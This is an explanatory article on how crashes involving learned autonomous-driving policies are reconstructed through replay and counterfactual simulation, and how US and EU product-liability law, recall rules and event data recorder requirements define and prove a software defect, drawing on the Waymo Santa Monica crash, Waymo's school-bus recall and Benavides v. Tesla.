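# Proving that a learned driving policy was defective in a crash: replay, counterfactual tests and the law

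## What does it mean to say that a learned driving policy was defective in a crash?

A learned driving policy is a controller that turns sensor input into driving actions and was at least partly trained on data rather than written by hand as rules. Such policies now steer driverless taxis and a growing number of private cars. When one of these vehicles crashes, investigators, regulators, courts and the company that built the system need to know whether the policy behaved defectively in that incident. Their evidence comes mainly from the data the vehicle recorded, replays of the crash in simulation, and tests that run the crash again with one thing changed.

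On 23 January 2026, a car with nobody inside it, operated by Alphabet's self-driving unit Waymo, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said the car had performed exactly as planned. That may well be true, since a car can hit a child without malfunctioning, but it leaves open whether the car was defective.

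### From sensor data to steering

For about two decades, most developers built driving systems as a chain of separate programs, known as a modular design. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and a localisation program works out where the car is on a map. Perception detects the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Programmers can write any of these programs by hand or train it on data, and a system may combine both approaches. For example, a trained network that detects pedestrians can feed a planner that follows hand-written rules.

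An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration. The network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts all of them, including those that process the raw image, to reduce the error in the final driving command. Nebot and Berrio Perez count version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, as the company's first true end-to-end system; a single network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as other companies taking this approach.

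The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the term "end-to-end" as overloaded, since many systems with that label keep their internal structure and train it jointly around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's design falls between modular and end-to-end. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned components that are trained together but also produce readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layout. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path.

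Those intermediate results matter a great deal to anyone reconstructing a crash. If the car's log holds a list of detected objects, an investigator can look up whether the software had detected the child and whether it had forecast that she would cross. With a network that goes straight from pixels to steering, the investigator has the images and the command, but little record of the steps between them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) contains a similar warning about "black box" failures in pure end-to-end designs. Waymo is hardly neutral, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour its own head start, but the difficulty for the investigator is real.

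### Why nobody can hold up the broken part

An expert can photograph a cracked brake line and compare it with a sound one from another car of the same model. This is not possible with a bad learned behaviour. No single weight contains an instruction to drive past a school bus, and the computer executes the code exactly as its programmers intended. Every car running that version of the software also has the same weights, so the expert has to compare the faulty behaviour with that of a different version, or with some behaviour that the software did not produce.

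A driving policy can learn bad behaviour that nobody programmed. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In imitation learning, the network learns to match what human drivers did, which works well in ordinary traffic but poorly in rare scenes, where examples are few and the drivers were inconsistent. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for safer outcomes, often in simulation, but its results depend on how well the engineers chose the reward and how faithful the simulator is. A policy can therefore drive competently for millions of miles and still fail in a kind of scene that its training hardly covered.

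Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good and unusually well documented example. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles and gives the share with the defect as 100%. Some of these cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The software had long had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, that had not caused this behaviour. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. In certain encounters, the software now computed that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

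The sensors worked throughout, and the old feature did what Waymo had designed it to do. The fault appeared only when that feature interacted with the new prediction method in front of a stopped school bus. All 3,067 cars had the defect, but Waymo knew of only 12 traffic citations, over about seven weeks, that it could tie to the behaviour. On the form, the line for the cause of the defect is blank, and Waymo's explanation appears under the description of the defect. The filing gives no details of the change to prediction, though Waymo elsewhere describes prediction as a task for its learned model.

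The case also shows that faults of this sort can be found. The first known event was on 22 September, and in October Waymo's engineers had identified the behaviour and developed a change to address it. But Waymo owned every affected car, held all the logs and could run any version of the software, while an injured person's expert starts with none of these advantages.

### Harm, avoidability and what the car ought to have done

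People who call a policy defective tend to conflate three claims: that the system did something harmful, that different behaviour would have avoided the harm, and that the system should have behaved differently. Each claim needs its own kind of proof, and the three can be separated in the Santa Monica crash.

No one disputes that the car struck the girl, but the details took longer to establish. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation five days after the crash, describes her running out from behind a double-parked SUV. By March, investigators had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car itself. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queued at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in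 front of it, behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. Replay belongs to this fact-finding stage. An analyst can feed the recorded data back through the software, or rebuild the scene in a simulator, to try to show what the software registered, when, and which commands followed.

To find out whether different behaviour would have spared the girl, an analyst needs a counterfactual test, which runs the crash again with one thing changed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives one result of this general kind. It puts the car's speed at about 17 mph before braking and under 6 mph at contact, and says that, in Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison with a human driver does not settle whether the car could have missed her, and the statement omits the modelled driver's approach speed.

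This can be roughly estimated from Waymo's own figures. Under steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by the same amount whatever the starting speed. Here it fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. By this estimate, a car that began braking at the same spot with the same force would have stopped short of the girl from any speed up to the square root of 253, or about 15.9 mph, so driving at 15 mph would have been slow enough. The estimate is crude because the speeds are approximate, real brakes take time to build up force, and a slower car would have reached the spot later, when she was somewhere else. A serious test would have to model all of this.

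Even if a serious test gave the same answer, it would not follow that the car should have been doing 15 mph. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, which counts in Waymo's favour, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about forty feet back, it was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Weighing these facts requires a legal or engineering standard for how a car should drive past a school in the morning, which no simulation can provide. NHTSA framed its investigation this way, asking whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution".

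A policy can also be defective without causing a crash. Waymo recalled software that had let its cars pass stopped school buses, although no collision had resulted, because a car should not do that even if it hits nobody. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones, attributes the behaviour partly to the system "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards. "Inappropriately" is a judgement about what the car should have done, and the parties in a contested case would mostly dispute that judgement.

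Automated vehicles make it especially easy to slide from "could have avoided the crash" to "should have avoided it." In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi argued that these vehicles are so much better equipped than people to avoid collisions that in almost any crash a lawyer may be able to argue that the car should have detected the danger and avoided it. They saw this problem in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian they thought a human driver would probably have hit as well.

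### Driver assistance and automated driving

What has to be proved also depends on the job the system was doing. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a person remains responsible for watching the road and taking over. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions, without needing a person to watch the road. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver assistance goes up to Level 2. An ADS starts at Level 3, where a person must still take over when prompted. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which doesn't require a person to be ready to take over.

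The division concerns responsibility and is a poor guide to how capable the software is. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive an entire city trip once the driver chooses a destination, but it is still driver assistance because the driver has to monitor it throughout. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin relied on the same end-to-end architecture, so closely related networks can fall on either side of the division.

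Marchant and Bazzi write that after a crash involving a Level 4 ADS, the question is whether the vehicle was responsible, since there is no operator to share the blame. The three claims are then almost entirely about the policy. With driver assistance, each claim also involves the driver. The design relies on a person to catch the software's errors, so showing that the software steered towards a barrier is not enough. Somebody must also establish whether the driver was watching and had time to react, and whether the product encouraged the driver to rely on it too much. The counterfactual test also needs two runs, one that changes what the software did and another that changes what the driver did.

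Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, expects that as systems take over driving decisions from people, a larger share of crashes will lead to claims against manufacturers over defective products, whereas most claims today allege careless driving. He also expects fewer crashes overall.

### Who has to decide

The NTSB investigates accidents to find their probable cause and recommend ways to prevent more of them. It does not assign blame, and its investigations have no adverse parties and do not serve to determine anyone's rights or liabilities (NTSB, 2022). The board has first access to the evidence and sole authority over how to test it. It can bring in organisations whose products were involved as "parties" to the investigation, and in the Santa Monica case it has brought in Waymo and the local police. The rules bar lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers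 from acting for a party. Engineers from the company that built the software can therefore help with the investigation, while the injured person's lawyers wait for the published findings.

NHTSA has to decide whether a safety defect calls for a recall, so it considers the whole fleet as well as the single crash. Its Santa Monica investigation began with one minor injury and covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, which makes sense because they all run the same system. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) told manufacturers that they must keep looking for safety problems in products already on the road, including automated technology, and contact the agency promptly when they find one.

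The manufacturer must decide what to repair, and it often acts first. Waymo had updated every car affected by the school-bus behaviour by 17 November 2025, two weeks before it decided to treat the matter as a recall. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations at issue came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. That same month Waymo recalled its software over cars that kept driving in closed freeway lanes, though it was still working on the remedy, so a company can accept that a behaviour is wrong before it knows how to correct it through training or programming.

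Civil courts decide whether someone must pay for one person's injury, under legal tests of defect that neither agency applies. Often a case ends before the court decides. In December 2017 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, collided in San Francisco with a Chevrolet Bolt that was driving itself for Cruise, General Motors' automated-driving unit. The Bolt had begun a lane change and then abandoned it. The police blamed only Nilsson in their report, but he sued General Motors. The company settled on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on whether the Bolt had driven as it should.

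## What does the law count as a defect in a driving system?

American courts sort product defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. This scheme comes from section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements don't bind courts, but courts have widely adopted these three categories, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook.

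Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints the definitions of manufacturing, design and warning defects. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", even if the maker was careful. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and the lack of that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe.

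The category of defect decides how much a claimant has to prove. A claimant alleging a manufacturing defect can point to how the product differs from its intended design. To prove a design defect, the claimant must show that the design itself is defective and, in many states, must also propose a better one.

### Are trained weights design?

The claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla* put this question to a federal judge. In 2019, a Tesla Model S in Florida ran a stop sign at about 62 mph, crossed a junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had looked down for a dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, but the parties disputed how much of it still worked while McGee was pressing the accelerator.

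The claimants argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and that the judge should leave the point open because experts had not yet settled how to classify them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) called this argument "specious" and threw out the manufacturing claim. Under Florida law, a manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular product, while a flaw "throughout an entire line of products" is a design defect. The claimants had no evidence that McGee's copy of Autopilot differed from the one Tesla intended.

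The same reasoning covers most learned policies, because every car running a release shares its flaws, as the cars in Waymo's school-bus recall did.

There is a stronger argument than the claimants' for calling a flaw in a learned policy a manufacturing defect. Engineers choose a network's structure, training data and objective, but nobody chooses its weights. If a faulty script strips the pedestrian labels from a batch of training images, the resulting weights depart from what the engineers' intended process would have produced, and the Restatement's definition doesn't limit how many copies may depart. Florida's rule seems to exclude this argument because the flaw would affect the whole product line, but a court elsewhere might accept it.

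A manufacturing-defect claim would not help in the more common case, where the engineers trained the policy as planned and it still behaved badly. To succeed, the claimant would have to define the "intended design" as a car that drives safely. Every harmful error would then be a manufacturing defect, leaving nothing for the design-defect category to cover.

The term "manufacturing defect" fits best when one car differs from the others. For example, a download may have damaged the software file, or a failed update may have left an old version in place. An investigator can check for this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the crashed car's software with that of the official release. The investigator can also run the official release on the recorded inputs. If its outputs don't match the log, the car may have been running different software, although replay itself can also cause mismatches.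 The claimant would still need a counterfactual test to show that the correct version would have avoided the crash. Marchant and Bazzi expect manufacturing claims to be rare and fairly straightforward, and most litigation over automated vehicles to be about design.

### The safety that ordinary people expect

Courts use two main tests for a design defect, and states differ over which applies. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in any way the maker could reasonably foresee, and the claimant does not have to propose an alternative design.

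Replay is useful here mainly for establishing what the car did and detected. In *Benavides*, Alan Moore, a crash-reconstruction expert for the claimants, relied on the car's "augmented video", camera footage overlaid with the objects the software had registered. He testified that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and Angulo, and that braking or an audible warning at that point would have left time to avoid the crash or at least slow the car considerably. Jurors may well think that a car should brake for something it has detected. Tesla replied that it had built its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane and had never meant it to stop for the side of a stationary vehicle.

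According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the whole dispute was about whether an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect Autopilot to avoid a broadside collision at night with a vehicle outside its lane. A replay can't show what consumers expect, so the evidence has to come from advertising, manuals and surveys. In one of Tesla's own surveys, nearly seven percent of respondents took the name "Autopilot" to mean that the car could drive itself.

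The test helps claimants most when a car breaks a rule that everyone knows. Marchant and Bazzi think most jurors would not expect a properly working automated vehicle to violate a traffic law and cause an accident. Driving past a stopped school bus is a very clear example of such a violation. People's expectations of a driverless car are much less clear when a child runs out from behind an SUV. Some courts have refused to apply the test to technology that the typical consumer does not understand.

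### Finding a better design

The risk-utility test weighs the danger of a design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In the Restatement's version, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, a feasible change that would have reduced the risk. This requirement is controversial, as CALI notes, partly because it appears to make one useful kind of evidence mandatory.

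For a learned policy, "the network should have braked" is not yet an alternative design, since it names the result the claimant wanted and leaves out how to get it. A usable alternative might be a network trained on more scenes with children near parked cars, an extra sensor, or a hand-written rule that caps the car's speed near schools. (Whether the company's own later software can serve as the alternative is a separate dispute.)

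The claimant must then use a counterfactual test to show that the same crash, rerun with the alternative in place, would have caused less harm or none. The claimant must also show that the change would not have made the car worse elsewhere, which is harder because retraining can alter a network's behaviour in scenes unrelated to the crash. For example, a policy that has become more cautious around parked SUVs might make the car brake hard for no reason and get hit from behind. The expert therefore has to run both versions through a large and varied set of scenes, which usually requires the company's software and simulator.

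A hand-written rule is easier to test because it acts only when something triggers it. In the Santa Monica crash, a rough estimate suggests that a car braking from 15 mph would have stopped short of the girl, which is some initial evidence that a 15 mph cap at drop-off time would have prevented the collision. A claimant who proposed that cap would still have to show how often it would apply, how much it would delay traffic and how the drivers behind would react.

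The experts in *Benavides* took the easier course of mainly proposing changes that did not alter a neural network. They said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and monitored the driver's face as well as the pressure on the steering wheel. General Motors had already restricted Super Cruise to suitable roads, and in 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other makers do the same, so the claimants could argue without any simulation that the change was practicable. The judge found this evidence strong enough to go to a jury.

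Manufacturers can run counterfactual tests too. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, drove a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo at target vehicles on a test track to show that no car of that year could have prevented the crash. The judge excluded the daylight runs, in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash. She allowed the night runs, in which the cars approached the side of a vehicle at about 60 mph. Those runs are relevant to whether better emergency braking was available in 2019, but not to the claim that Autopilot should have been unavailable on that road.

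The plaintiff must also show that the alternative design would probably have made a difference. Florida requires proof that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, so the defendant wins if the probabilities are evenly balanced. An expert's alternative that avoids the crash in only half of the equally plausible reconstructions is therefore not enough. The law also does not require the safest possible design, and courts have generally rejected the argument that a company should have sold a different category of product. Marchant and Bazzi think this would defeat a claim that a Level 2 car was defective merely because it was not a Level 4 car.

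They are less convinced by the defence that nobody could have foreseen the scene. In their example, a car runs a red light because it mistakes a green balloon for a green signal. They think a jury would probably make the manufacturer pay, because it put the car on the road knowing that the car might behave dangerously in situations nobody had anticipated.

Proving any of this requires expert testimony. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by a woman who blamed a faulty Tesla touchscreen for her crash but offered no expert testimony. The judge held that claims about complex software and vehicle controls require it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

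### Warnings and drivers who rely on the system too much

Failure-to-warn claims matter mostly for driver-assistance systems. They are of little use to pedestrians hit by driverless taxis, who had no chance to read a warning or act on it.

McGee had not read the pages of warnings about Autopilot in Tesla's manual. In Florida, that normally defeats a failure-to-warn claim, because better wording would not have helped someone who never read it. The Florida district court let the claim proceed because the manual was available only electronically and, according to the claimants' expert, was hard to reach, so Tesla itself might have been responsible for McGee's failure to read it. The car displayed messages to pay attention and be ready to take over, but they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The court classed them as instructions, which do not satisfy the duty to warn.

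A log can show which alerts the car gave and when, but re-running the software will not show what McGee would have done after a clearer warning. His testimony that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes bears on that question, and experiments with other drivers could add evidence. Burke Robertson (2024) recommends that courts treat the person and the software as one system when allocating liability, and that customers bring fraud and warranty claims when manufacturers overstate what a car can do. Such claims could put pressure on a company before anyone gets hurt.

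### Judging the machine as a driver

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that courts should judge a system's driving rather than its design. They propose a legal fiction called the "computer driver", which a court or jury could find negligent whenever its driving fell short of the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence.

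A negligence claim is attractive partly because it would cost less to bring. Smith has warned that if claimants must show how and why an automated system performed badly, many will be unable to afford it, especially those with minor injuries. In a negligence claim, they would not have to propose an alternative design or search through the network. Another attraction concerns jurisdiction. In the United States the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, and an automated driving system could count as either. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, argue that a separate category for computer drivers would avoid that uncertainty and keep decisions about liability with the states.

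In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) believes that present law probably makes manufacturers strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. He would apply the milder negligence standard to a manufacturer that had shown its machine was safer than a reasonable person. In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) adds that this would encourage people to use AI once it outperforms them, and that judging what a machine did is simpler than judging its design.

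Koopman and Widen offer negligence as a workable route for claimants, while Abbott offers it as a reward for manufacturers. The disagreement is partly about what the law already requires. A claimant alleging a manufacturing defect does not have to prove carelessness, so switching to negligence would make the case harder. A claimant who must produce a reasonable alternative design would probably welcome the change, because that claimant already has to argue about reasonableness and also do the engineering work the design requires.

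The natural test is to put a reference driver into the reconstructed scene and compare its driving with the system's. Waymo offered this kind of evidence when it said that an attentive human would have hit the girl in Santa Monica harder. If the model behind that claim is sound, the claim would help Waymo under a negligence standard. It would count for less under a risk-utility test, which compares the car with a better-designed Waymo.

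A weakness in the proposal is that a human standard could excuse a machine for not using abilities that no person has. In the Tempe crash, the Uber car's lidar reportedly detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact, on a dark road where a human driver might well have hit her too. A court could count the lidar among the "similar circumstances", but it would then be asking what a human with lidar would do, and nobody has much experience of that.

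Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks the calls to overturn conventional liability are unnecessary and run against the aims of tort law, the law on compensation for injuries. He would "let the robot speak for itself". The phrase plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a court infer fault from the accident and is related to the malfunction doctrine.

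### Can the fleet's safety record settle the matter?

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 that replaying a crash is often the wrong way to judge a driving system's design. When one operating system drives a whole fleet, he reasoned, its design should be judged by the fleet's performance, whatever the circumstances of a particular crash. A manufacturer would meet its duty of reasonable design if premarket testing showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing what the car costs to insure. Geistfeld wanted to spare manufacturers uncertainty that might delay a life-saving technology.

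Courts have not treated other products this way. General Motors once defended pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks by arguing that they were safer overall, even if slightly more dangerous in side impacts. Marchant and Bazzi report that judges and juries focused on the type of crash in front of them and rejected the argument. Marchant and Bazzi see an economic case for this, since the manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries over everyone who benefits from the product. They also concede the danger Geistfeld had in mind, because lawsuits were driving useful vaccines off the market before Congress stepped in.

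Geistfeld's proposal is also hard to apply to learned policies. He would keep manufacturers strictly liable when a programming error makes the operating system malfunction, and use fleet data only when the system is fully functioning. These cases are fairly easy to tell apart with hand-written code. Waymo's school-bus fault is harder to classify, because it could be either a malfunction or the ordinary imperfection of a working system. The classification would decide the case and would require replay.

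The data are also hard to get before launch. Marchant and Bazzi cite an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that a vehicle would need at least 275 million test miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver. A fleet of 100 cars could take more than a decade to drive that far. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, but with many versions of the software. The release that caused the school-bus problem was only about a month old when the first known violation occurred.

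### The regulator's idea of a defect

Under the federal Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety-related defect. The Act counts defects in performance as well as in construction, components or materials, and it defines safety as protection from unreasonable risk of accidents. NHTSA does not have to show that anyone was injured or that an alternative design existed. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use could be enough to establish a defect, even if the government had not identified the engineering cause. Waymo's school-bus recall therefore did not require a collision or a stated cause.

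For this purpose the useful replay covers many scenes, because a single reconstruction reveals little about how often a version of the software fails.

A decision by NHTSA does not settle a civil case. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white tractor-trailer that its sensor had failed to distinguish from a bright sky, killing the driver. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *When Autonomy Underperforms*, NHTSA opened a defect inquiry and closed it the following January without seeking a recall. The NTSB investigated the same crash and recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Years later the judge in *Benavides* relied on that recommendation when she let the claimants seek punitive damages.

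In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) argues that NHTSA should do much more. The agency has mostly set minimum standards and left the remaining risk to state courts. Fodouop argues that it could now use the industry's logs and simulators to reconstruct each crash precisely and revise its standards in response. He thinks this would control the risk better than lawsuits do. It would also give judges a written standard for driving behaviour, which they now have to work out case by case.

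### Europe's test and the problem of updates

Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

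The test resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but it concerns what people are entitled to expect, which surveys of their actual expectations will not settle. A claimant does not have to offer an alternative design, though one that would have prevented the crash would surely help. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, any recall, and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A product is not defective merely because a better product or a later update exists.

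Companies generally retrain driving policies and send out new versions rather than letting them learn by themselves on the road, so the rules on updates may matter more than the rule on learning. Under the Restatement, a court asks whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". That test is hard to apply to a fault like Waymo's, which arrived in a software release months or years after the cars entered service. Waymo also keeps its cars and sells rides, so an American court might first have to decide whether it had distributed a product.

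Under the directive, a company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and a product it puts into service commercially is covered even if nobody buys it. The product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates, and the court takes into account when that control ended. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the cause is software under its control, including an update it issued or a safety update it failed to issue.

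One remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, and that time also extends through the period of control. A simulation could provide direct evidence on this point, since the defence should fail if test methods available when the company released the software would have exposed the behaviour. Claimants must still prove the defect and its causal role, though the directive lets courts presume them in some cases.

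| Legal element | What someone has to show | Test or evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The crashed car departed from its intended design | Software fingerprint; reproduction check with the official release; re-run with the correct version |
| Design defect: consumer expectations | The car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | Replay of what the car detected and did; advertising, manuals and surveys |
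| Design defect: risk-utility | A practicable alternative would have reduced the risk without greater harm elsewhere | Closed-loop re-simulation with the alternative; trials across many other scenes; comparable products |
| Causation | The defect probably made a difference to the injury | Counterfactual tests over the range of plausible reconstructions |
| Inadequate warning | A better warning would probably have changed the outcome | Log of alerts; driver's testimony; experiments with other drivers |
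| Negligence of a "computer driver" (proposed) | The driving fell below that of an attentive, unimpaired human | Re-run of the scene with a reference driver |
| Adequate premarket safety (Geistfeld's proposal) | The fully functioning fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles | Aggregate test data; replay to check for a malfunction |
| Safety defect under the Vehicle Safety Act | The vehicles pose an unreasonable risk to safety | Fleet logs; replay of one software version across many scenes |
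| Defect under Article 7 of the EU directive | The product lacked the safety people may expect or the law requires | Replay of the crash; comparison of versions before and after an update; recall records |

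## What do vehicles record, and what must they record?

Much of the evidence needed for these legal tests exists only if someone arranged before the crash to keep it. Several governments now regulate what vehicles record around a collision. Some rules require only a few readings of speed and braking, while others also cover camera images and lists of detected objects. The usefulness of each record depends on what data a replay of the crash would need.

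### What a faithful replay needs

To replay a crash, an analyst mainly needs raw sensor data: camera frames, lidar and radar returns, and readings of the car's own speed and rotation. Compressed video is a poor substitute because compression changes the pixels, which can change how the network responds. The recording also has to begin well before the crash, because many driving networks carry information forward from earlier frames, for example about a pedestrian who has just gone behind a van. A replay that begins too late will lack that information.

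The analyst also needs the exact software release, including its weights. A replay of Waymo's school-bus violations with the previous release might have shown nothing wrong. The analyst needs calibration data too, which give the position and angle of each sensor. If the analyst has a camera's angle wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres away will appear almost 90 centimetres to one side of its real position. The map must be the version the car was using, since the company may have corrected a lane marking or a speed limit afterwards.

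Differences in timing, which are easy to overlook, can change the result of a replay. In a modular design, the planner often uses the most recent results it has received from the other programs. If a camera frame arrived a tenth of a second late on the road but arrives on time in the replay, the planner may choose a different path. Some planners also generate candidate paths at random. To reproduce them, the analyst needs the random-number generator's seed, the starting number that determines its sequence.

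The software can run without a record of its earlier internal outputs, such as the objects it detected and the paths it considered, but the analyst needs that record to check the replay because two runs can produce the same steering command for different reasons. The logged commands also help with this check, and comparing them with the car's motion shows whether the car carried them out. If the software commanded full braking and the car barely slowed, the brakes are the first thing to check.

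Some companies also employ remote staff who advise driverless cars in uncertain situations. Their messages are inputs too. If a remote worker mistakenly reported that a junction was clear, a replay without that message could make the worker's mistake look like a software fault, or fail to reproduce the crash.

The car could store identifiers for the weights and maps instead of the files themselves, since the company normally has both on its servers. But an identifier is useless if the company has deleted the version it refers to or won't hand it over.

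### Speed and braking

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. The US rule for these devices, Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety regulations, dates from 2006. It standardises the EDRs that manufacturers choose to install but does not require them to install one. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety says that over 99 percent of vehicles have an EDR.

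The original rule required five seconds of data before the crash, sampled twice a second. At 62 mph, the speed of the Tesla in *Benavides*, a car travels nearly 14 metres between samples. A 2022 study for Congress found that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres before crashes at junctions or off the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, with a deadline of September 2027.

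Manufacturers objected, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave them more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must meet the new standard from 1 September 2028, half from the same date in 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from 2031. Small manufacturers have another year. A car built in early 2031 could therefore still legally record only five seconds.

Even the longer record covers only the car's motion and controls. It has no camera images or detected objects, and the rule does not require it to show whether automation was on. When a car hits a pedestrian, there may be no record at all. EDRs typically record only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, according to Chen and Hynd (2025) in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of their advice to the British government. An EDR can miss a collision like the one in Santa Monica,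 where the girl was hit at under 6 mph.

The rules on access and content reflect privacy concerns. In the United States, the data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, and anyone else needs consent, a court order or another legal exception to access it. The UN regulation on car EDRs, published by EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. This protects drivers, but an investigator has to document separately which car a file came from and which crash it describes.

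### Who was in control

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, has required a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) since 2021. The DSSAD logs each change of control between the driver and the automation, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre and serious failure, with the date, the time and an identifier for the software.

Germany's road traffic act has a similar rule. Section 63a requires a car with a Level 3 or higher system to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The authorities can demand this data, and the car's keeper must arrange for injured people to get it if they need it for a legal claim. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. For driverless vehicles,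 section 1g adds speed, acceleration, the software version and commands sent to the vehicle from outside.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Union. As adopted, it lists 17 kinds of event that the system must record, including the start of an emergency operation, a detected collision and an aborted lane change. Each entry has a date and time, GPS coordinates and, "as appropriate", a reason. It must also be traceable to the software then in use. The Commission amended these rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment added provisions for automated valet parking and lifted limits on how many vehicles a manufacturer could get approved.

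If the Waymo in Santa Monica had carried a recorder of this kind, an investigator could learn that the system was driving, when it began emergency braking and whether it detected the collision, but not when the software first detected the girl. The regulation also lets each recorded time be wrong by up to a second, and a car at 17 mph travels about 7.6 metres in that time. This would make it difficult to match the entries to a school's surveillance video. However, the regulation requires entries with the same timestamp to show the order in which the events happened.

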